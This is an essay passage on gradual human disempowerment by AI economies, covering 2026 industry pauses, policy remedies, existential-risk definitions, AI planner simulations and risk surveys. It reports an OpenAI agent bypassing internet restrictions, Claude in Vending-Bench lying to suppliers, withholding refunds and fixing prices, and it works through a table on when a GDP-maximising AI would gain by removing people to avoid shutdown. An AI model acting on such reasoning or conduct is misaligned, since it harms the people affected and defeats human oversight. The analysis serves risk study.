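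Governments have brought powerful industries under control before, but slowly. Britain passed its first law to protect apprentices in cotton mills in 1802, but hardly anybody enforced it. It introduced professional factory inspectors in 1833 and a ten-hour limit on the working day for women and young people in 1847. In the United States, Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, and the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, after the company had dominated oil refining for about thirty years.

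In both cases the government could govern without the industry's help, and factory owners needed workers, who could strike. Reform could also come several decades late because the means of achieving it still existed. If AI weakened those means year by year, the same delay could make reform impossible.

Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool against concentrated AI power. Breaking up a dominant company would reduce its influence over politicians, but it might also speed up automation, because firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model automate more when they have more rivals.

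### What happened in 2026

Slowing AI down became a respectable idea in 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, following the July letter "Pacing the Frontier". He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

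Companies also stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which ended on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company suspended further training and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

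These decisions show that a leading company can stop even when stopping is expensive. But they were mostly responses to security failures, in which an AI had broken into something or ignored a restriction. An economy that gradually stops serving people might never produce an incident of that kind. The companies also paused the development or use of particular models, while customers kept using AI in their businesses. Companies can also abandon their promises. In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

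On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. These are the two countries whose agreement would matter most, but they haven't agreed to limit anything.

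Four days later, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Shulman argues that governments act once they understand the danger. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies described dangers publicly, and Trump declined to slow down. But he may not have believed them, and Shulman had in mind trusted AI advisers, not executives with products to sell.

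### Keeping a way back

Some measures could keep reversal difficult but possible while people work out what they want. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because such limits give up some economic value and so create a temptation to evade them.

*Broad ownership of capital* would give citizens an income from the automated economy that doesn't depend on wages, or on the government's goodwill if they hold the shares directly. The main objection is that this income wouldn't give them control. A citizens' fund that pays out part of its income could grow very rich and still own a shrinking share of the economy if other owners reinvested everything. English landowners similarly kept their estates during the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Voting shares would help only if shareholders could understand what they were voting on.

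*Taxes on automation* can slow the replacement of workers, pay for redistribution and subsidise work by people. Companies may respond by moving abroad or relabelling what their software does. A successful tax could also bring on the intelligence curse, because the finance ministry would collect more as automation spread and so have a reason to favour it. In the earlier seven-firm example, a tax of 30 on each automated task raises an average of 10.5 per task across the industry when firms automate 35 per cent of tasks, and would raise 19.5 if better AI later took automation to 65 per cent. Paying the revenue straight to citizens would reduce the ministry's incentive, though a later government could redirect the money.

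A third measure would *limit companies that own themselves*. The law could forbid AI systems to own assets, and require every company to have human owners who could dismiss its management and receive its profits. This would rule out the automated fund that reinvests everything and is accountable to nobody. But a company could comply by paying someone to sign documents without reading them, much as companies in tax havens hire nominee directors. Real supervision takes time, so companies whose owners supervised them properly would lose business to the others unless inspectors could tell them apart. A company could also move to a country without the rule.

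Finally, governments could publish indicators of human influence alongside GDP. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI. They also suggest tracking how much money AI spends unsupervised and how complex laws have become. Nobody knows what level should cause alarm, and Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points as an open research question. An indicator could also look healthy even if people approved whatever the AI recommended.

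A government could get better evidence of whether it could reverse course by practising. Hospitals regularly test their emergency generators to check that they would work in a power cut. Similarly, a region could run its food distribution without the automated system for a week each year, and a company's board could overrule its AI on a real decision and see whether the order was carried out. Such exercises would cost money and cause some disruption, so a government under pressure to raise output would be tempted to cancel them.

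## How does this differ from extermination, and would it be a catastrophe?

Most stories in which AI destroys humanity end in an attack. Kulveit and colleagues contrast their own scenario with one in which misaligned AI systems may behave well for a while, then act suddenly to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that nobody can stop them. In that scenario, people die because they are in the way or might fight back. An economy run for output could use the same technology without any such attack.

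| | Extermination | Economy run for output |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or months once the attack begins | Years or decades |
| Intent | An AI means to kill or disable people | Nobody means to harm anyone |
| Who acts | AI systems that have escaped control | One AI with official backing, or competing companies and states |
| What people notice | Perhaps nothing, then a disaster | Growth, new products and fewer decisions that matter |
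| Warnings | Perhaps a failed attempt or a deception that somebody catches | Many small signs, none of them alarming on its own |
| Survivors | Few or none | Nearly everyone, at least at first |
| Defence | Security, testing and a working off switch | A limit in the AI's goal, or rules that bind all the rivals |

Even a "slow" change could take less time than many countries need to reform their pensions. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that only one to five years might pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete.

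A company can do a lot to prevent an AI attack by guarding its servers, testing its models for deception and being able to shut them down, but these measures would not stop a government from abolishing public holidays. Jay Chooi, whose company tracks what robots can do, says in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* that AI could take over the world by "continuing to do what it's supposed to do". Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, recommends "strategic friction", having people do part of the work at fixed points so that they stay attentive and keep their skills. That could help on the slow path, but it would hardly slow an AI that was already attacking.

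### Would the difference last?

A strict maximiser has two reasons to get rid of people eventually. People use resources that could go into machines, and they might switch the maximiser off or give it a different goal. In the fully automated economy described earlier, keeping people comfortable lowers long-run output by about 12 per cent.

Suppose an AI cares only about output a hundred years from now, and would get 100 units of output then if it succeeded in removing everybody today. If it leaves people alone, it can expect at most 88 units, and fewer if they might switch it off in the meantime. If it tries to remove them and fails, they switch it off and it gets practically nothing.

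| Chance each year that people switch it off | Output it can expect if it leaves them alone | Removing them pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 88% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 80% |
| 1% | 32 | 32% |
| 3% | 4 | 4% |

The risk of being switched off soon gives the AI a far stronger reason to attack people than the cost of feeding them does. If that risk is 1 per cent a year, the AI has only about a one in three chance of still running after a century, so even a risky attack would be worthwhile.

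A maximiser therefore has a stronger motive to attack people who keep a small chance of stopping it than people who have given up all control. But people who have given up all control are the easiest to remove, and 12 per cent is enough of a motive when success is nearly certain. An AI that grew stronger every year would also have reason to delay an attack, so decades of peaceful growth would not show that it was safe.

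The AI might still leave people alone for several reasons. One is that output may depend on them. If machines couldn't do certain jobs, and output without people would be only 50 units, removing people would never be worthwhile in the first two rows of the table. In the third, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were at least 64 per cent. People would lose this protection once machines could do those jobs.

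A rule could also protect people. If the AI's goal reserved 10 units a year for them and gave no credit for any other use of those units, removing people would free no resources for the AI's other aims. The AI would still have a motive to stop people from changing its goal, unless its designers had found a way to make it accept correction. An ordinary law, enforced from outside by courts and police, would protect people only while the police were stronger than the AI.

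The exact wording of the goal also matters. GDP depends on market prices, and it isn't clear what those would be if one AI owned everything and nobody bought anything. An AI rewarded for output per person would have a reason to shrink the population, but also to keep at least one person alive, because output per person is undefined when the population is zero.

Finally, the AI may be too weak to try to remove people. An AI that manages one country's taxes and power stations would still face every other country's army. The argument that a maximiser would remove people therefore depends on the AI having great power as well as the goal. An AI that gained this power gradually would go through a long period in which it did better by cooperating.

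In the competitive version, no single system decides whether to keep people. People may still die out, as they do in Critch's story when the companies use up what people need to live. Christiano told Filan that, without great care, AI systems would end up running most of the militaries that matter. If people then tried to turn the machines off, that could lead to violent conflict.

But he doesn't expect them to resist much. He compares humanity to someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions to subordinates have no effect, and who can't find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible. On this view, the same economy could drift peacefully or end in a war, depending partly on how hard people tried to regain control of it.

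### Going hungry in a rich economy

The slow path can also kill people without a war. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they can't meet their basic needs. In the relative form, almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as huge computing centres that run calculations no human understands or needs.

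Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural side of this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, and museums and websites spread their work, yet these peoples have little influence on the states they live in. The comparison shows that a culture can flourish and still be marginal. The history behind it is less reassuring, since these nations lost most of their land through war, disease and broken treaties.

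Absolute disempowerment could happen through prices. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Things that mainly need computing could still be cheap, so a family might have unlimited entertainment but not enough to eat.

For example, suppose a family has an income of 100 and spends 10 on food. Its income grows by 10 per cent a year, which is very fast by historical standards. The economy grows by 25 per cent a year, and land and energy prices rise at the same rate, as they would if the owners of land and energy kept the same share of output. Food prices also rise by 25 per cent a year, while all other prices stay constant.

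| Year | Income | Cost of food | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 5 | 161 | 31 | 131 |
| 10 | 259 | 93 | 166 |
| 15 | 418 | 284 | 134 |
| 18 | 556 | 555 | 1 |

For the first eleven years, the family gets richer in every sense. By the eighteenth year, its income has grown more than fivefold, but it can barely afford to eat. Poorer families reach this point earlier.

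Better farming would delay the crisis. If each meal needed 12 per cent less land and energy every year, food would stay at a tenth of the family's income. That rate could not last for ever, because a meal has to contain a certain amount of energy, but a few decades of it would help a great deal. A government could also guarantee food instead of money, or reserve farmland. Farming uses nearly half of the world's habitable land today, so either policy would at first be a large concession in an economy where every hectare had a more profitable use.

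Something like this happened on a smaller scale in Bengal in 1943, when two to three million people died in a famine during a wartime boom. Amartya Sen calculated in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the food supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Military spending and construction in and around Calcutta had pushed up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages didn't keep pace. Other historians think the harvest was much worse than the official figures suggest, so prices may explain less than Sen believed. Either way, the labourers were priced out while better-paid people in the same province ate.

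### What counts as an existential catastrophe?

In everyday usage, an existential risk is a risk of extinction. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan uses the term this way in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, a conversation with Yascha Mounk. By that definition, an economy that keeps people alive can't be an existential catastrophe, however badly they live.

Philosophers who study existential risks usually don't limit them to extinction. Bostrom's definition also covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential, and his 2013 paper lists several ways this could happen without extinction. The GDP scenario is a good example of one of them, *flawed realisation*, in which humanity develops all the technology it could ever have but uses it in a way that is dismal and irreversible.

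Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A simple way to apply this is to compare the best future still open to us with the best one that was open before. If only a small fraction of the value remains, the potential has been destroyed, even if everybody is alive.

Ord includes dystopias that nobody can escape, and sorts them by who wants them:

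- In an *undesired* dystopia, nobody wants the society they live in, but they can't coordinate to change it. Ord mentions market forces that cause a race to the bottom.
- In an *enforced* dystopia, a small group wants the society and imposes it on everyone else, as a worldwide totalitarian state would.
- In a *desired* dystopia, most people want the society, but they are mistaken, and it falls far short of what they could have had. One of Ord's examples is a world that never recognises some serious injustice.

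The competitive version is an undesired dystopia almost by definition. The single-maximiser version is an enforced dystopia if a government or a few owners insist on the goal. If they later want to abandon the goal and the AI prevents it, no human group wants the society any longer, but the AI still enforces it. Either version becomes a desired dystopia if people grow up content with it.

Christiano, by contrast, told Filan that he draws no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses. He thinks about what fraction of its potential humanity can expect to lose. If people failed completely to align AI, he would put the loss close to, but below, 100 per cent, because the result would probably not be quite as bad as "a barren earth". This seems a better way to think about the GDP scenario than a yes-or-no definition, because the outcome could be anywhere from mass starvation to permanent luxury.

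### Would a comfortable life without control be a good one?

The starving population is easier to judge than a society whose people live well but can't change the economy. Suppose a woman called Maria lives to 120 in good health. She has a large flat, close friends and two children, and has never worked for money. She can vote, but no parliament has changed anything important about the economy for generations, and none could. Nearly all of the world's output goes into building more machines. Whether Maria's society is a catastrophe depends a great deal on what makes a life go well.

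*Pleasure.* If only pleasure and suffering matter, Maria is doing very well, and probably better than most people alive today. The clearest objection is a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Scientists can connect you to an *experience machine*, which makes you feel that you are writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences in advance and forget that they aren't real. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the feeling of it.

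Their refusal may partly reflect a fear of change. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had spent their lives in such a machine and could now leave it. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay.

The thought experiment also applies only partly to Maria, whose friends and children are real. It would apply fully to people who spent their days in the virtual worlds and drug-induced contentment that Kulveit and colleagues expect to become cheap. Someone who cares only about pleasure could still think Maria's society a catastrophe, because it spends almost everything on machines that give nobody pleasure, when it could have supported far more happy people. That judgement would change again if the machines could feel pleasure themselves.

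*Satisfied desires.* On this account, a person's life goes well if they get what they want. Maria wants the life she has. But her society may have shaped her wishes to fit what it could offer, much as Anna's assistant taught her to want more things to buy. Philosophers call such wishes *adaptive preferences*. The standard example is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

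Sen gave a real example from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, when a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Sen concluded that the widows had learned to regard their deprivation as normal.

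A common remedy is to count only the desires people would have if they knew the alternatives and how their desires had formed. That would work for the widows, since doctors could examine them. It is much harder for a whole society because, as Christiano points out, people who have gone down a bad path end up happy with where they are, and nobody outside can tell them to try again. We can at least ask what choices people had while their desires were forming. If Maria's ancestors tried several ways of life and kept this one, her contentment is better evidence than if no one ever had an alternative.

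*Objective goods.* Some philosophers think certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These usually include knowledge, friendship, health and achievement. Maria has friendship and health, but achievement is harder for her because machines do everything useful better than she can.

Mathematicians recently experienced this on a small scale. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts that addressed nearly 400 difficult problems. *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian version of an essay for The New York Times, describes how the journalist Ezra Klein's father, a retired mathematician, reacted. Two of the problems were central to his field, and he had thought both completely out of reach. He wrote to his son that he was glad, for the first time, to be retired. The newly founded Association for Human Mathematics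 objected that mathematicians had not wanted anybody to do this work.

People can still achieve things that machines do better. Millions play chess, decades after computers overtook the world champion, and a marathon runner doesn't mind that a car is faster. But a mathematician who proves a theorem also wants to find out something nobody knew, and that kind of achievement would become rare. Maria's life therefore scores well on some items and badly on others, and the lists include no rule for adding them up.

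*Self-government.* If a good life requires people to have a say in how they live, Maria's society fails, however generous it is. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, Maria can decide where to live and whom to love only as long as the economy keeps paying for her way of life.

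Today's voters can remove a government together, and fairly often do, but neither Maria's generation nor any later one can. That difference remains even though most people govern very little today. A single vote almost never decides an election, and a factory worker who takes orders all day might envy Maria's freedom to do as she likes.

Maria's society therefore does well on pleasure and satisfied desires, if one looks only at the people in it. It fails on self-government, and the result on objective goods is mixed. Calling it an existential catastrophe also requires judging that humanity could have had something much better. Kulveit and colleagues make that judgement, writing that losing the ability to direct resources towards chosen ends would be an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never fell below today's level.

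### The argument over the bargain in autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people began to argue publicly about whether to accept this kind of life. Klein asks his readers to imagine a red button. If Americans press it, China pulls so far ahead in technology and wealth that Americans can no longer follow what is happening, and they can never get control back. In return, they get new medicines, cheap energy and more money than ever, and they may not have to work. Klein thinks many people in the AI industry are offering the same bargain, with AI in China's place.

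One of his examples is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who warns that AI could kill everybody. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, Coxon nevertheless told the comedian Jon Stewart, "I actually believe in this future utopia". He expects a fully automated economy with no jobs, in which the profits provide high incomes for everyone.

In early November, Altman wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately limit AI progress, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On 25 November, Madison Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives at other companies objected to a view common inside Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of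 handing power to AI* says her sources told her that some Anthropic employees think humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this.

In a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full, Amodei argues that a society should never give up self-determination for efficiency, whether to an autocrat or to an AI. He writes that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that a society should keep its self-determination even if they were right. He also calls it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will.

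Nobody who runs a leading AI company spoke in favour of the bargain. But Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that expecting a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and that some people in those circles thought a handover would be good. Elon Musk has warned for years that humans will be like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives, which is a fair description of comfortable disempowerment.

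Amodei separates government by AI, which he rejects, from AI that does larger tasks on its own, such as designing a drug or writing software. He favours much of the latter, though he would limit AI that builds its own successors and might slow some uses to protect jobs. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry increasingly struggles to keep the two apart. Claude already wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase in September, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

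The argument about gradual disempowerment challenges this distinction. If citizens have influence because states and companies need their work, automating enough tasks removes that influence, even if people remain legally in charge. The executives' statements are therefore reassuring mainly about the single-maximiser version, in which somebody has to decide to hand over control, because nobody makes that decision in the competitive version. Altman seems to recognise this problem. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports him saying that companies would have to allow for competitive pressure and for accidental as well as intentional transfers of control.

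There is a serious case for accepting the bargain. Around 800 million people live on less than three dollars a day, and they have very little control over the world economy to give up. People already leave surgery and air traffic control to experts they can't check. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a sharp attack on Amodei, concedes that if robot surgeons were clearly better, letting humans operate could become unethical, and that the same might happen in one field after another. Human governments have started wars and caused famines that a competent and well-meaning AI would presumably have avoided.

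The essay's answer is that choosing a robot surgeon for yourself is very different from a few technologists making such choices for everyone, permanently. Later generations would live under the bargain without having agreed to it. Once people have given up control, they also can't enforce the promise of medicines and income, so whether they receive them depends on the AI's goals.

If the leading countries act together, people may not have to choose between wealth and control. If taking the time to check what the machines are doing slowed growth from 25 per cent a year to 20, the economy would become a hundred times larger in about 25 years instead of 21. That delay of four or five years would still matter, because about 60 million people die every year and better medicine might save many of them.

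## How likely is it on the evidence of 2026?

No government is known to have put an AI in charge of its economy and told it to maximise GDP. But researchers have tried this in simulations, and the AI got people to work longer.

### What researchers have told AI to maximise

Early AI planners had broader goals than output. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained one to set income tax rates in a small simulated world where four or ten AI workers gather materials, trade and build houses. They rewarded it either for the workers' average well-being, with extra weight on the poor, or for equality multiplied by productivity. In an earlier paper with the same main title (2020), the planner achieved 47 per cent more equality than an untaxed market and 11 per cent less productivity. The product of the two was about 31 per cent higher, so this planner gave up output that a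 GDP maximiser would have kept. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to a real economy.

Most of the later planners also had broader goals. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked a language model to set taxes to maximise the welfare of up to 100 simulated workers. In one version, the workers voted every year on whether to replace the planner. *TaxAgent* (2025) judged its language-model planner on equality and productivity together. In *ADAGE* (2025), a planner that aimed to maximise households' welfare succeeded because the households worked less.

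In *TaxAI*, Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a simulated government four goals, including GDP growth. One learning program raised GDP while households worked more, consumed less and became worse off. By the paper's figures, the richest tenth of households ended up with about 92 per cent of all consumption. Another program reached a higher GDP and also improved welfare, though not as much as it could have. So the harm in this simulation came partly from the first program being worse at maximising GDP.

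The closest thing to a GDP maximiser so far appeared in November. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, built a simulated American economy whose households behave roughly as real ones did in spending surveys. A language model proposed tax or pension policies, tested them in the simulator and chose one. The table compares its results in the final year, 2025, with its results when it pursued the same goal without the simulator.

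| Goal | What the planner chose | Hours worked | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, using taxes | Lower and less progressive income tax | +13.3% | +8.9% |
| GDP, using pensions | Later retirement and mostly lower contributions | +3.1% | +2.1% |
| Welfare, using taxes | Higher and more progressive income tax | −12.4% | −11.1% |
| A larger pension fund | Contributions of 17.5% instead of 9.4% | −3.4% | −2.5% |

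In the first row, hours rose more than GDP, so output per hour fell by about 4 per cent. All of the extra output came from extra work, equivalent to lengthening a 40-hour week to 45 hours. In the third row, the planner raised welfare 34 per cent by shrinking the economy.

This is to be expected from a measure that doesn't subtract lost free time. But it is weak evidence about real people, because the simulator predicts changes in working hours badly. Its typical error was 94 per cent of the normal variation between households, so it did little better than guessing the average. Also, the planner could change only taxes and pensions, and its households couldn't vote it out.

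These experiments show that telling an AI to pursue GDP is easy, and that researchers do it as one test among several. The next step may be to train models directly on economic results. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) puts a language model into six macroeconomic simulators, where it sets policy and receives an economic reward.

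### What governments use AI for

Governments mostly use AI to forecast, advise and handle paperwork. The European Central Bank has used a machine-learning model to help prepare its interest rate decisions since late 2022, according to Investor.bg's *AI принуждава централните банки да преосмислят инфлацията и лихвените проценти*. The model tracks about 60 indicators for signs of inflation but does not choose a policy. A model at the Czech central bank also makes forecasts rather than choosing policy. Its average error in predicting quarterly GDP is 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists (EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026)).

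Russia's finance minister said in April that AI now advises officials on how to divide up the budget, but that a person always makes the final decision (Lenta.ru, *Силуанов рассказал о помощи искусственного интеллекта при работе над бюджетом*, 2026). Officials would have little influence if they nearly always accepted the advice, but he didn't say how often they reject it.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest. It plans to run half of its government processes and services on AI that can carry out tasks and make decisions on its own, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of AI integration*. Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government* adds that the country already uses AI in its three-year federal planning.

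The Emirates also plan to double GDP to 3 trillion dirhams by 2031. The minister in charge of the AI programme calls AI a key enabler of this target and expects the country to meet it early (Aletihad (2026)). The main elements of the single-maximiser version are a powerful AI, a growth target and a government able to impose both.

Even so, the programme's official aims are efficiency and better services, and there is no sign that anybody rewards the AI for GDP. An assistant that processes visas faster may help the economy grow without aiming for growth. The target is also fixed at 3 trillion, so an AI that pursued it could stop there, unless the government then raised it.

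Elsewhere, officials are still working out how to use AI. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* describes a survey of 60 economies, which found that governments often use AI informally and only for individual tasks.

### Are households losing their place in the economy?

According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, household spending made up about 68 per cent of US GDP in 2025, up from about 60 per cent in the 1960s. If machines were replacing people as customers, that share should be shrinking.

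This figure doesn't show which households do the buying. Moody's Analytics estimated that the richest tenth accounted for nearly half of consumer spending in 2025, although surveys of household budgets give a much lower share. The 68 per cent also includes medical care that the government pays for. Consumption could therefore stay high for a long time while most families became worse off. But if the economy were already leaving people out altogether, this figure would show signs of it, and it shows none.

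The labour share fits the scenario better. In American businesses outside farming, it fell from above 60 per cent in 2000 to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its series in 1947. But much of the fall came before 2012, when no language model could do office work, and economists usually attribute it to globalisation, earlier automation and the growing power of large companies. At the average pace since 2000, the share would take well over a century to reach zero. Wages can also rise while the labour share falls, as Autor and Kausik showed.

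AI investment has had the most visible effect. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. Excluding this investment, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent.

The calculation exaggerates the boom's effect on growth, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the economy has begun to build machines for their own sake. The United States imports much of the equipment, and GDP subtracts imports. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would also have been lower, and other industries would have invested more. Furman guessed that this might have replaced about half of the lost growth.

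Investors expect people and companies to buy AI services, whereas the steel and robot companies in Scott Alexander's scenario sell only to each other. An investment boom shows that GDP can grow for a while without households buying much more, but not that an economy can run without households as customers.

Official forecasters don't expect a transformation soon. The Bank of Canada's *The AI transformation* (2026) calls the effect on output and jobs uncertain. The New Daily's opinion article *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026) says that forecasts by Australia's Treasury and Productivity Commission imply benefits that would roughly maintain the status quo. Its author finds such modest numbers odd given the hope for machines that outperform human experts. Forecasts that assume AI won't replace most workers would be no use if it did.

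### Can an AI run a business?

The production web needs companies that can manage without people. Trials so far have involved something much smaller, usually a shop.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the model into discounts and partly because it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

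Newer models did better, and by December 2025, with improved tools and another AI as their manager, they mostly made a profit. But when The Wall Street Journal tried the system in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, also tests models in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, the best result at that time. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Later models have presumably come closer.

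Opus 4.6 had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It lied to suppliers and promised customers refunds that it didn't pay. In a version where it competed with other models, it also got them to agree on prices.

The price-fixing result matters for the competitive version because a cartel makes money by selling less. AI companies that were good at maximising profit might therefore produce less than honest ones, and an economy full of them could be bad for people without raising GDP. The trial also shows that the production web is still far away. A vending machine's customers are people, and in the real shop they were able to ruin the business with polite requests.

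### Why the change may be slow

Companies are taking up AI steadily but not very fast. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same question in a Census Bureau survey. At that pace, it would take another 13 years for every firm to use AI, though this is a rough guide at best because adoption often speeds up in the middle. The survey also counts a firm as a user even if it only drafts its advertisements with a chatbot, so these figures don't measure how many firms have handed over their management to AI.

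AI can also speed up one task without speeding up the whole job. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study of software developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Much faster coding can lead to a much smaller increase in releases, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes 36 per cent of the time spent on a release, and everything else, such as deciding what to build and testing it, takes as long as before. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, each release takes 77 per cent as long, so developers can produce 30 per cent more of them. If coding took no time, they could produce only 56 per cent more.

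The remaining tasks are the "weak links" that Jones expects to hold back growth, and they keep people in work. But the calculation assumes that AI improves at only one task. A system that also learned to plan and test software would remove the limit, and many companies are trying to build one. The lack of downloads may last longer because people have only so much time for new apps, though this wouldn't limit an economy that sold to machines.

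Slow adoption therefore makes lock-in less likely in the next few years, and is much weaker evidence about the next few decades. It also gives governments time to react. But the shift described in *Gradual Disempowerment* is gradual by definition, so slow adoption is compatible with it.

### What probabilities have people given?

Hardly anyone has estimated the probability of this exact scenario. Jay Chooi, whose company tracks robots, told CBS News that gradual disempowerment was at "the very top" of his list of worries, along with engineered pandemics and destructive cyberattacks, but he gave no probability.

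In 2021, Critch estimated in the discussion under his post on the production web that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humanity dies out against its will. He put the chance of a single system taking over the world at no more than about 3 per cent. He said both estimates had fallen significantly in three years because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers and governments had begun to press for regulation.

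Shulman gave no number in reply. He thought that aligning each AI reasonably well with its own user would remove most of the risk. He also thought the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but probably wouldn't.

Also in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. The respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge which kind of disaster was responsible. The options included the slow failure in Christiano's essay, a takeover by a superintelligence, a war and deliberate misuse. The respondents disagreed widely, most were unsure of their own answers, and no scenario was a clear favourite. So specialists took the slow failure about as seriously as the better-known scenarios. Their answers don't show how likely any of these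 scenarios is, because they were assuming that a catastrophe had happened.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question covered both death and disempowerment. The table gives the median answers, along with estimates Christiano published the same year.

| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
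| Critch, 2021 | Cultures give up control step by step until people die out, this century | At least 10% |
| Critch, 2021 | A single system takes over the world | At most about 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | 10% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI systems take over | 22% |
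| Christiano, 2023 | People irreversibly spoil their future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

The AI researchers' second answer is twice as high as their first, though it should be lower, because the second question covers only one of the ways the same disaster could happen. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap still suggests that many had no firm opinion. Christiano also warned readers not to take his own numbers very precisely, and said he gave different ones on different days.

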